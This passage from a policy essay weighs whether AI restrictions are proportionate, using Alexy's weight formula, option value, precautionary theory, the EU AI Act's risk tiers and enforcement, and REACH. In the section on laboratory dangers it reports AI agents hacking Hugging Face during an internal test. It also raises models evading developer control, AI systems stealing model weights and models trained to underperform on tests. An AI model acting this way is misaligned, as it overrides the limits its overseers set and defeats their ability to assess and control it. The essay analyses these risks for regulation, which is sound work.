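The top line describes the right and the bottom line describes the aim. *I₁* is how intensely the measure interferes with the right, and *I₂* is how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. *W* is the importance of the right or the aim regardless of the facts of the case, on the same scale. *R* is the reliability of the premises on each side. It is 1 if they are reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false.

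The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the legislature may decide either way.

To apply the formula to AI, suppose that the right and the aim have the same general importance and that the measure will certainly burden developers, so *R₁* is 1. AI catastrophe is serious, so *I₂* is 4. The result then depends on how severe the measure is and how reliable the premises behind it are.

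| Measure | Interference | Reliable premises | Plausible premises | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Light (1) | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Licensing | Moderate (2) | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Training ban | Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A government could require disclosure even if its premises were only as reliable as the weakest in the table. It could impose a training ban only if its premises were rated reliable, and even then the result would be a stalemate. The premises must cover both the danger and the measure's ability to reduce it. The evidence on mass death through misuse might count as plausible, whereas the evidence on the last steps towards extinction is closer to "not evidently false". With these ratings, neither danger would support a ban.

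### How much depends on the grading

This result depends on some generous assumptions. The table scores disclosure against the full seriousness of AI catastrophe, just as Alexy scores tobacco warnings against the whole danger of smoking. But *I₂* is supposed to measure what the aim would lose without the particular measure, and publishing information might reduce the risk only a little. If that loss is light, *I₂* is 1, and even a disclosure duty would be disproportionate when the premises are merely plausible.

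Other choices favour the ban. Alexy accepts that the right to life matters more in general than the freedom to act as one likes. If life scores 4 and the freedom to do business scores 2, the result for a ban based on plausible premises falls from 2 to 1, which puts the ban within the legislature's discretion.

Judges might also grade the ban as a moderate interference. The Constitutional Court upheld the prohibition of cannabis although it found parliament's factual assumptions only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. With that score, a serious interference would have outweighed even the most important aim, so Alexy infers that the prohibition was at most a moderate one. A government could likewise argue that a compute limit is at most a moderate interference if developers remain free to train smaller models. However, Alexy inferred the grade from the court's decision, and a formula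 that can be fitted to decisions after they are made is of limited help in predicting them.

The result also depends on how many grades the scale has. Alexy offers a nine-step scale from 1 to 256 as well, which can distinguish extreme cases such as life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub, a very serious interference for a very trivial reason. A judge might give AI catastrophe 256 and a training ban 64, the lowest of the serious grades. If the premises about catastrophe are rated plausible (½), the result is 64 / (256 × ½), or ½, and the ban passes. It failed on the three-step scale because that scale gave the ban and the catastrophe the same score. Alexy also allows finer grades of reliability, and a lower score for weak evidence could reverse the result again.

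In *Principios formales*, Alexy (2014) later divided reliability into two factors, which he multiplies together. One is for factual premises and the other is for normative premises, such as a claim about how much future people count. If both kinds of premise are merely not evidently false, the aim keeps only a sixteenth of its weight, and even disclosure fails with a score of 4.

The legal scholar Riehm objects that the scale is not transparent and that the method breaks basic rules of arithmetic. These examples make the first objection hard to dismiss. In defence of the method, Alexy argues that the numbers only illustrate judgments for which a court must give reasons, and that judges can compare unlike things because they ask how much each matters under the same constitution.

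Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapt the formula to the EU AI Act but leave out reliability for simplicity. They would treat a result between 1 and 4 as proportionate, whereas Alexy would reject anything above 1. Their version may suit AI systems whose effects are well documented, but for AI catastrophe it omits the reliability score, which determines the result in most of the table's cases.

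EU judges do not calculate with the formula, but it helps identify what a disagreement is about. Two people may agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and that a ban is severe, and differ only on how reliable the evidence is.

### What waiting is worth

Alexy's formula makes no special allowance for irreversible harm, except that those applying it may grade such harm as more serious. Economists have a more specific reason to treat it differently. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do something irreversible now. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision its quasi-option value.

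*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) compares precaution against irreversible harm to buying a financial option. An investor may buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine, because owning the land allows them to mine it if costs fall. Similarly, a regulator can accept a cost today to keep the ability to prevent a loss later.

A small example shows how large this value can be. Suppose a new kind of AI model would bring €10 billion in benefits this year and €100 billion next year. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also cause an irreversible loss of €900 billion. The government can let developers train it now or make them wait a year, during which researchers find out whether it is dangerous.

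| Choice | Calculation (€ billion) | Expected value (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | 10 + 100 − (0.1 × 900) | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | 100 − (0.1 × 900) | 10 |
| Wait, learn the answer, train only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Never train | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth €90 billion and training now is worth €20 billion. A simple cost-benefit test would still approve training now, because it compares the €20 billion with zero. The quasi-option value is €80 billion, which is how much more waiting is worth if it provides the answer than if it doesn't.

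All of that value comes from learning. If the researchers were certain to find nothing, the government should let developers train at once, since delay would only cost it the first year's €10 billion. If they had some chance of finding the answer, waiting would be worthwhile as long as that chance exceeded 1 in 8. (An eighth of €80 billion is €10 billion, the benefit lost by waiting.)

This supports a timed pause accompanied by research. It gives much less support to a training ban with no planned review, because a government gains nothing from new information it never intends to use. The World Trade Organization's rules on provisional measures similarly require governments to seek the missing evidence. In *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, von Schomberg (2006) writes that proportionate precaution in European practice does not aim at categorical bans, partly because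 they might jeopardise learning, but does not rule them out in individual cases.

Some information about AI may come only from training models, so a pause would be most valuable if it let researchers study existing models and train new ones under controlled conditions.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

The two-period example assumes that the government knows the probability and size of the loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that, for some catastrophes, ignorance about extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

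Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing €1 billion, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. The first possibility adds €100 million to the expected loss, the next adds €10 million, the next €1 million, and the total stays below €112 million. Statisticians would say this distribution has a thin tail. Now suppose the tail is fat, and each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely. Every step then adds another €100 million, and the total keeps growing as long as worse outcomes remain possible.

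Weitzman was writing about climate change. Nobody has observed how modern societies fare when the Earth warms by 10°C or more, so past data cannot show that the tail is thin. Weitzman combined a fat tail with the common assumption that losing a euro hurts more as people get poorer, and let the hurt increase without limit as consumption approached zero. The expected loss then became infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. The calculation needs some upper limit on the loss, and Weitzman worried that the answer could depend heavily on which limit an economist chose. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

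William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to ruin has no limit. The second condition implies that society would give up almost all its income to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, and no society behaves that way. Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but denied that the theorem makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis useless.

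Nordhaus's objection also applies to AI. The EU example counted only people now living in the EU, which keeps the expected loss finite. But that limit is a choice, so Weitzman's concern about arbitrary limits still applies even if the infinite result does not hold. A sudden loss of control over AI might also give governments little warning, whereas warming takes decades, which gives them a chance to change course if the early signs are bad.

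### Sunstein's two positions

Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who later proposed a version of it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong principle should be rejected because it "leads in no direction at all". A law that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids new technologies, but it also forbids the regulations that would stop them, since doing without a technology can cause harm too, and even inaction carries a risk.

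The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drafted in 1998, is open to this charge. It calls for precautionary measures when "an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Training a powerful AI model raises such a threat, and enforcing a ban that delays new medicines arguably does too.

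The charge is weaker against EU law, because the Commission, in its 2000 communication, asks officials to compare the consequences of acting and of not acting. The comparison doesn't settle which consequences matter more, but officials have to consider both.

Sunstein's later work proposes narrower principles that single out certain risks for extra care. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an option to prevent irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unknown, and taking special precautions against worst-case outcomes that would be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends the second recommendation on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.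 Third, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

The first two grounds are compatible with cost-benefit analysis, since a careful analyst would count the full loss and ignore the next election. Only the third goes beyond it. If nobody can assign probabilities, a government might follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to AI, maximin seems to favour a training ban if the worst outcome of continued training is extinction and the worst outcome of a ban is slower progress. But someone who believes advanced AI could prevent a deadly pandemic will describe the ban's worst outcome differently, so the incoherence problem returns in a smaller form.

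### Steel's answer

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to solve this problem in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel requires consistency and efficiency.

Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid that precaution. The Commission's consistency criterion instead compares a measure with those taken against similar risks. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the government should prefer the one with the fewest harmful side effects. Efficiency is close to the legal necessity step.

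Suppose a government decides to restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing mass death. Misuse of AI to make biological weapons would probably meet that standard. The government must then ask whether a ban on AI training could cause mass death in an equally plausible way. If the ban would only slow some medical research for a few years, perhaps it could not, and the ban would pass the consistency requirement. It might still fail on efficiency if safeguards aimed at biological weapons worked as well as the ban.

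Suppose the government lowers its evidence standard so that extinction through loss of control also counts. Under the same standard, it would have to count the possibility that superintelligence would cure ageing, which Bostrom uses to argue for launching it. A long ban might then lead to billions of deaths, and the government would have to reject the ban under the same rule it used to justify it. The government can avoid this contradiction by showing that the evidence for the danger is better than the evidence for the cure, or by choosing a shorter pause.

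Steel's reading therefore answers the claim that precaution always contradicts itself. But a rule can be consistent without settling exactly how to weigh the two kinds of harm against each other. If a ban would cause many deaths, but too few to count as the kind of catastrophe the rule covers, officials must still decide whether the extra safety justifies those deaths.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

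Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that expert alarm about AI is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage", and that waiting for conclusive proof may mean acting too late. They compare this situation to that of small island states, whose representative said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" during the climate negotiations of the early 1990s.

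If a ban on AI delays a medical treatment by five years, the deaths it would have prevented in that time are irreversible too. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working cannot be recovered. Calling an AI catastrophe irreversible therefore does not by itself show that it deserves more weight than the deaths a ban might cause.

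The two-period example can include those deaths if we suppose that the new model would also have saved lives during the first year. At the EU example's value of €4 million per life, the €70 billion that the government gains by waiting is worth 17,500 lives, so waiting would be the wrong choice if it led to more deaths than that. The catastrophe in the two-period example is fairly small, though, equal to 225,000 deaths at the same value. If it would instead kill all 450 million EU residents, a 10% chance of it would amount to 45 million expected deaths, and training at once would be the better choice only if a one-year delay led to about that many deaths or more.

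Extinction differs from deaths during a delay partly because it ends all future choices. After a pause, society can still build the technology and enjoy its benefits, though it can't bring back those who died waiting. Option value accounts for this loss of choice, which is a reason to give up more to avoid extinction than the number of deaths alone would justify.

Sunstein also describes a second conception of irreversible harm, taken from environmental ethics, in which some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the goods that money can buy. He stresses that this does not make them infinitely valuable, and that the conception recommends a way of thinking about a problem rather than a particular policy. Human extinction would be such a loss on almost any view. But money cannot replace a patient who dies either, so anyone who refuses to put a price on human extinction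 should also hesitate to put a price on a patient's death.

### Where the rankings differ

Legal balancing and cost-benefit analysis agree about many measures. Under both, a light duty is easier to justify than a heavy one. In the EU example, a 0.2% chance of catastrophe made licensing better than a ban. Alexy's formula gives the same order on plausible premises, with licensing at 1 and the ban at 2.

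If the probability of catastrophe rose to 1%, the economist would switch to the ban, since the threshold for preferring it was about 0.28%. Under Alexy's formula, the ban would still fail unless the evidence also improved, because the formula scores the quality of evidence but has no separate score for probability. Better evidence can even move the two methods in opposite directions. If scientists established beyond doubt that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, the economist would reject both the ban and licensing, because even licensing required a probability of at least about 1 in 18,000. Under the formula, the premises would count as fully reliable, and the ban would reach a stalemate unless judges treated such a remote danger as less important.

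The methods also treat weak evidence differently. A cost-benefit analyst who thinks a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance reduces its weight a thousandfold, while the lowest single reliability score in Alexy's formula reduces it only fourfold. EU law gives no weight to a hypothetical risk, but a risk with just enough evidence to avoid that label could keep a quarter of its weight in the formula. A developer would therefore have strong reason to argue that the risk of extinction is hypothetical, whereas a cost-benefit analyst would see little difference between evidence just below that threshold and just above it.

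Legal balancing gives money less weight than cost-benefit analysis does. At €4 million per life, a cost-benefit analyst would treat the training ban's €1 trillion cost as equivalent to 250,000 deaths. In EU practice, as von Schomberg explains, health takes precedence over economic concerns. An industry could not defend a product that killed 250,000 people by showing that it earned slightly more than €1 trillion. This priority can make a precautionary ban easier to defend in law than in economics, unless the ban itself would delay medical treatment.

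Rights can make other measures harder to defend. A government might propose to read every AI researcher's private messages to find secret training projects. If the programme would prevent an expected loss much larger than its cost, a cost-benefit analyst who counted only money and lives would approve it. The analyst could add a price for lost privacy, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. Alexy argues that interference with a right becomes harder to justify as it becomes more severe, until hardly any gain can justify it. On that view, the government could not justify the programme by pointing to a larger catastrophe.

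## Are the EU AI Act's risk tiers proportionate?

In the cases so far, officials or judges weighed one measure at a time. In the EU AI Act of 2024, lawmakers did much of the weighing in advance by sorting AI into tiers, with heavier duties for higher tiers. They graded AI systems, meaning finished applications, by use, and separately graded general-purpose models, which developers can build into many applications, by capability. In recital 26, they describe this risk-based approach as a way to make the rules proportionate.

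### Systems graded by use

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces | Prohibited |
| High | Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or keeps transport networks safe | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
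| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No additional duties |

The Act's prohibited tier now contains nine practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ninth in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In the recitals, lawmakers defend this ban as proportionate because it is "closely tailored". Developers may still give a system the technical ability to make images, and a company may keep selling a general image generator if it takes reasonable and adequate precautions against abuse. A training ban, by contrast, would forbid developers to create a capability at all.

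The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date did not justify the extra compliance costs. They also let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. This follows the logic of the necessity step, since a duplicate requirement adds a burden without adding protection.

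The EU AI Act addresses catastrophic risks mainly through its tiers for models. Its tiers for uses of AI do little about these risks. A chatbot does not count as high-risk under the Act when someone asks it for help with a pathogen, nor does an AI agent when its developer tests how well it can hack.

### Models graded by capability

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training compute. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from some of these duties.

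The Act places heavier duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's guidelines use as an indicator that a model is general-purpose.

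Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the upper tier. The provider therefore carries the burden of proof, as a medicine maker does when it applies for approval.

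The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users, among other things. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and hacking. These duties combine disclosure with mandatory risk assessment, but the Act does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model.

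The 2026 amendments left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged, although the European Commission describes it as "currently under review".

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is brief, so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission and the member states accept the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but companies may use another. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the lawmakers emphasise that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance.

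The Code's safety and security chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under its proportionality principle, companies should match the depth of their assessments and documentation to the risk at each stage of a model's life. Under its precautionary principle, they should consider where AI research is heading when the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. If an authority based a ban on such extrapolation, a court might call some of it conjecture. That objection is weaker here because the companies have agreed to extrapolate, and the immediate result is more study.

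Companies that sign the Code also promise to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They define the criteria themselves, including the capability levels at which they will take further precautions. In its 2000 communication, the Commission called the choice of acceptable risk "eminently political". Under the Code, a company makes that choice first, and the Commission may then question its reasoning. No official limit sets how much protection the duty must achieve, so it is hard to say whether a milder duty would protect people equally well.

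### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

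The Commission began with its mildest power, the request for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that officials asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing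 a model, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have used these powers so far.

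A recall would be much easier to challenge than a request for information. Article 93 lets the Commission act only "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no separate standard of evidence for a recall. A provider could argue that the Commission should have ordered safeguards first, and the necessity step would support that argument if safeguards would have protected people equally well. Recalling a model that people have already downloaded might also fail the suitability step, because the provider cannot retrieve the copies.

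### Does training compute track danger?

EU courts do not appear to have ruled on whether the model tiers are proportionate. If they did, the compute threshold would probably pass the suitability step, because a measure need only contribute to its aim and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. It is harder to say whether the threshold is a good proxy for danger.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then a model could have that ability, and be no less dangerous, while staying well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a larger model's answers, or improve any model by letting it reason for longer in use,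 which adds no training compute.

The Commission could designate such a model, but the definition of high-impact capabilities might make this difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. If a cheap model matched that score today, its developer could argue that it was too far behind the most advanced models to belong in the upper tier. The Commission might answer that the model's wide reach gave it an equivalent impact. But someone planning a biological attack needs only a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not better ones exist, so a definition tied to the most advanced models can come to exclude models that are still dangerous.

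The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also covers some models that it arguably should not. When lawmakers chose it, a training run that size cost tens of millions of euros, which only a few companies could afford. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed it with models that are unremarkable by then. These companies can contest the classification, but they must pay to produce the evidence.

The Commission's review cannot fix both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it would relieve ordinary developers but miss more of the dangerous models that take little compute to train, and lowering it would have the opposite effects.

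Training compute is useful as a first filter, as tonnage is in chemicals law. A company plans its computing budget before training starts, so it can notify the Commission before the model exists. Tests for dangerous capabilities require a model to test, and a developer might train a model to do badly on a known test. The compute threshold is therefore easier to defend as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of how dangerous it is. Article 52 partly treats it that way by letting providers argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, but the full duties apply unless they succeed.

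### Dangers inside the laboratory

The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI, so rules that applied only after a model's release would have come too late. Article 55, however, covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the Commission "when developing" a systemic-risk model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. This suggests that the company thought its duties covered the incident, although its view does not bind a court.

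The Act has a gap, however, because it exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. That exemption is hard to reconcile with Article 55 unless the article's duties apply while a company is developing a model it intends to sell. A company that kept its strongest model for its own use might owe the EU nothing, particularly if it trained the model in another country. Under recital 97, using a model for purely internal processes generally does not count as placing it on the market if the use is not essential to a product or service and affects nobody's rights. A company that used the model to write code for its commercial products would find it harder to rely on that exception.

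The Commission's strongest powers under Article 93 are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and all three concern access to the market. The article does not mention stopping a training run. If an unreleased model began to evade its developer's control, the Commission could ask questions and threaten fines, provided the Act applied at all, but a recall would be pointless because nobody outside the company would have the model.

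The Code of Practice goes further than these powers, since its signatories promise to stop development if they judge the risk unacceptable. For unreleased models, the EU therefore depends heavily on a voluntary commitment and on the company's own judgment of what is acceptable.

The Act would still be suitable in the legal sense, because protecting people from released models contributes to its aim. But it provides the least protection in an area with some of the strongest evidence for loss of control.

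### Could lawmakers have drawn the lines more precisely?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it. Lawmakers relied heavily on public consultations and gathered little evidence about actual harm. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council proposed further prohibited and high-risk uses with little or no explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". They leave out autonomous weapons and vehicles, for example, while covering many less dangerous applications.

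His examples are weaker than his point about evidence. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, which helps explain why the Act excludes military AI. Vehicles have their own safety laws, and lawmakers expected to add AI requirements to those. But the lack of evidence is a problem for a law that is supposed to match duties to risks. It also affects the model tiers, because lawmakers added them during negotiations on the Commission's 2021 proposal.

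A court would probably not annul the tiers because of that history. The Commission lost the fipronil case because it had not compared action with inaction, but the EU legislature has more freedom than the Commission. The Court of Justice held in a 2019 case about firearms that lawmakers may, in particular circumstances, do without an impact assessment if they have enough other information to judge proportionality. By 2023, lawmakers negotiating the AI Act could consult published research on the dangers of general-purpose models. Ebers himself thinks the Commission can fix most of the Act's defects through guidelines, technical standards and amendments to the lists.

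Novelli and colleagues, writing about a draft of the Act, object that it assigns a risk level to a whole area of application, whatever the circumstances. They propose a more precise method, which assesses realistic scenarios using a framework that climate scientists developed for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An assessor looks at the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond, then considers how these factors interact with each other and with other risks.

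The Hugging Face break-in shows what risk tiers could gain by considering exposure, vulnerability and response as well as hazard. The hazard was a group of agents that were good at hacking. Their connection to a download service exposed other systems to them, an unknown flaw in that service made those systems vulnerable, and OpenAI's slow response let the attack continue. The same agents on a physically disconnected network would have posed a much smaller risk, yet the compute threshold would put them in the same tier either way.

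The final Act includes a limited version of this approach for AI systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can show that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls within a high-risk area, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The right to rebut the presumption plays a similar role for models.

There is also a good case for broad categories. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that such categories give regulators clear priorities, which makes it easier to hold lawmakers to account, and that they direct spending towards the more dangerous uses. They also let a company work out its duties before it invests. Case-by-case judgment would give every provider a reason to describe its model in the most harmless scenario, and the provider usually knows more about the model than the regulator does.

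Reviewing models case by case also costs money. Suppose 30 models exceed the threshold, 20 of them are harmless, and the upper-tier duties cost €5 million per model. Applying the duties to all 30 would waste €100 million on the harmless ones. If a full investigation cost €4 million per model, examining all 30 would cost €120 million, more than it could save. The regulator might also clear a dangerous model by mistake. Case-by-case review would become worthwhile if investigations were much cheaper or the duties much heavier.

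When assessing proportionality, the Court of Justice took into account the cost of checks in *Fedesa* and the difficulty of supervising users in the *Bayer* appeal. A provider challenging the AI Act's tiers at the necessity step would have to show that assessing systems individually was less burdensome and plainly just as protective. That would be difficult while evaluators still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities.

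### Do the duties rise with the risk?

The Act's obligations for general-purpose models increase with risk from one tier to the next. Providers of ordinary models must complete paperwork, while providers of systemic-risk models must also carry out evaluations, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain security. Within the upper tier, the Act makes almost no distinctions. Article 55 uses the same wording for a model that barely crosses the threshold and one trained with a thousand times as much compute. Under Article 56, codes of practice should include measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, so any finer grading depends on the Code of Practice and on how the Commission enforces the Act.

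How much effort the Act requires for high-risk systems depends on a few flexible terms, which the legal scholar Teichmann reads together as a standard of reasonableness. A provider must consider misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a busy doctor relying too much on a diagnostic tool, and then take appropriate precautions in line with the state of the art. Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Teichmann's view, a provider should not deploy a system if that risk is still unacceptable after state-of-the-art precautions.

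Teichmann connects these provisions to the British safety law principle that companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. Suppose software helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first, and an extra check would prevent one death every ten years. At €4 million per life, the check is worth €400,000 a year. If it costs €600,000 a year, a cost-benefit analyst would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it because the cost does not grossly exceed the benefit. If it costs €40 million a year, neither test would require it.

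ALARP does not fit perfectly with EU law. The Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and a precaution can be feasible but very expensive. Novelli and colleagues also note that ALARP has a limited and controversial place in EU law. The Commission once sued the United Kingdom for using a similar standard in workplace safety law. The Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the standard was compatible with EU rules, because the Commission had not identified clearly enough what those rules required.

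Extending the principle to systemic-risk models would be even harder. It is possible to count hospital deaths and estimate how many a check would prevent. For loss of control, nobody can say how much risk remains after a given precaution, so a developer cannot show that the next one would be grossly disproportionate. A strict reading of the principle might then require the developer to keep adding precautions indefinitely, while a loose reading would let it stop whenever it thought it had done enough.

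Ebers objects that the Act considers the risks of AI but not its benefits. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to accept a risk if the device's benefits outweigh it. Some of the most accurate diagnostic systems are also the hardest to explain, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits a similar trade-off between transparency and accuracy. He also doubts that risk tiers suit fundamental rights because, in his view, a practice either violates a right or does not. This objection goes too far, since courts that apply proportionality, as Alexy describes, regularly classify an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious before ruling on whether it is lawful.

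The omission of benefits matters less for the current model rules than it would for a ban, because the duties in Article 55 cost money and may delay a release but do not take a useful model away from anyone. If the Commission recalled a model that hospitals or researchers depended on, it would have to weigh their losses at the balancing step, even though Article 93 does not mention benefits.

The burden also depends on the size of the company. A provider with €10 billion in revenue could easily spend €5 million a year on evaluations and security, which is 0.05% of its revenue. The same bill would take 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earns €20 million. The 2026 amendments extended some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but they did not rewrite Article 55. A start-up whose model had just crossed the threshold and showed no unusual capabilities in tests would therefore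 have the best case for calling the upper-tier duties disproportionate. It could ask the Commission to remove the model from the tier before it had to challenge the Act itself.

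## Would the graded duties of EU chemicals law suit AI?

EU chemicals law grades duties more finely than the AI Act, which barely grades them within its upper tier of models. The main chemicals law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, which covers the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Under REACH, a company's duties increase with the quantity of a substance it makes, and increase again if the substance is found to be dangerous.

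### No data, no market

Before REACH, companies could keep selling roughly 100,000 substances that were already on the European market in 1981, even if nobody had tested them properly. An authority that suspected a danger had to gather the evidence itself. In the 1990s, authorities chose 141 of these substances to assess first, and they had not finished assessing them when lawmakers adopted REACH in 2006.

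Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", gives companies a reason to collect information about their substances, because missing information now keeps a product off the market, whereas it used to protect the seller. Unless an exemption applies, nobody may make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year without registering it. To register, the company must collect information on the substance's properties and uses, assess the hazards and send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), as HSA, Ireland's health and safety regulator, explains.

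The rule requires the producer to supply evidence, but not to prove that a substance is safe. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, usually within three weeks, and issues a registration number, which does not mean it has approved the substance. REACH is therefore milder at this stage than the strong reading of precaution, which would require proof of safety first. Garnett and Parsons observe that the less evidence an authority needs to establish a threat, the more of the burden of proof passes to the company. REACH shifts that burden to the company in stages.

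### From one tonne to a ban

At one tonne a year, the company reports basic physical properties and the results of short tests, such as those for skin irritation and mutations in bacteria. At 10 tonnes it adds a 28-day toxicity study and a first screening for effects on reproduction. At 100 tonnes it adds a 90-day study and tests for harm to unborn young, and at 1,000 tonnes it adds further reproductive studies and sometimes a cancer study. The company must propose the longer animal studies to ECHA and wait for approval before running them.

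From 10 tonnes the company must also carry out a chemical safety assessment. If the substance is hazardous, the company estimates people's exposure in each use and compares it with a safe level. Suppose rats show no damage at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people, and among people, gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams. Workers who absorb 0.2 milligrams are at 40% of the limit, so the company can treat the risk as controlled. If they absorb 0.8 milligrams, it must improve the ventilation, find another way to reduce exposure, or advise against that use.

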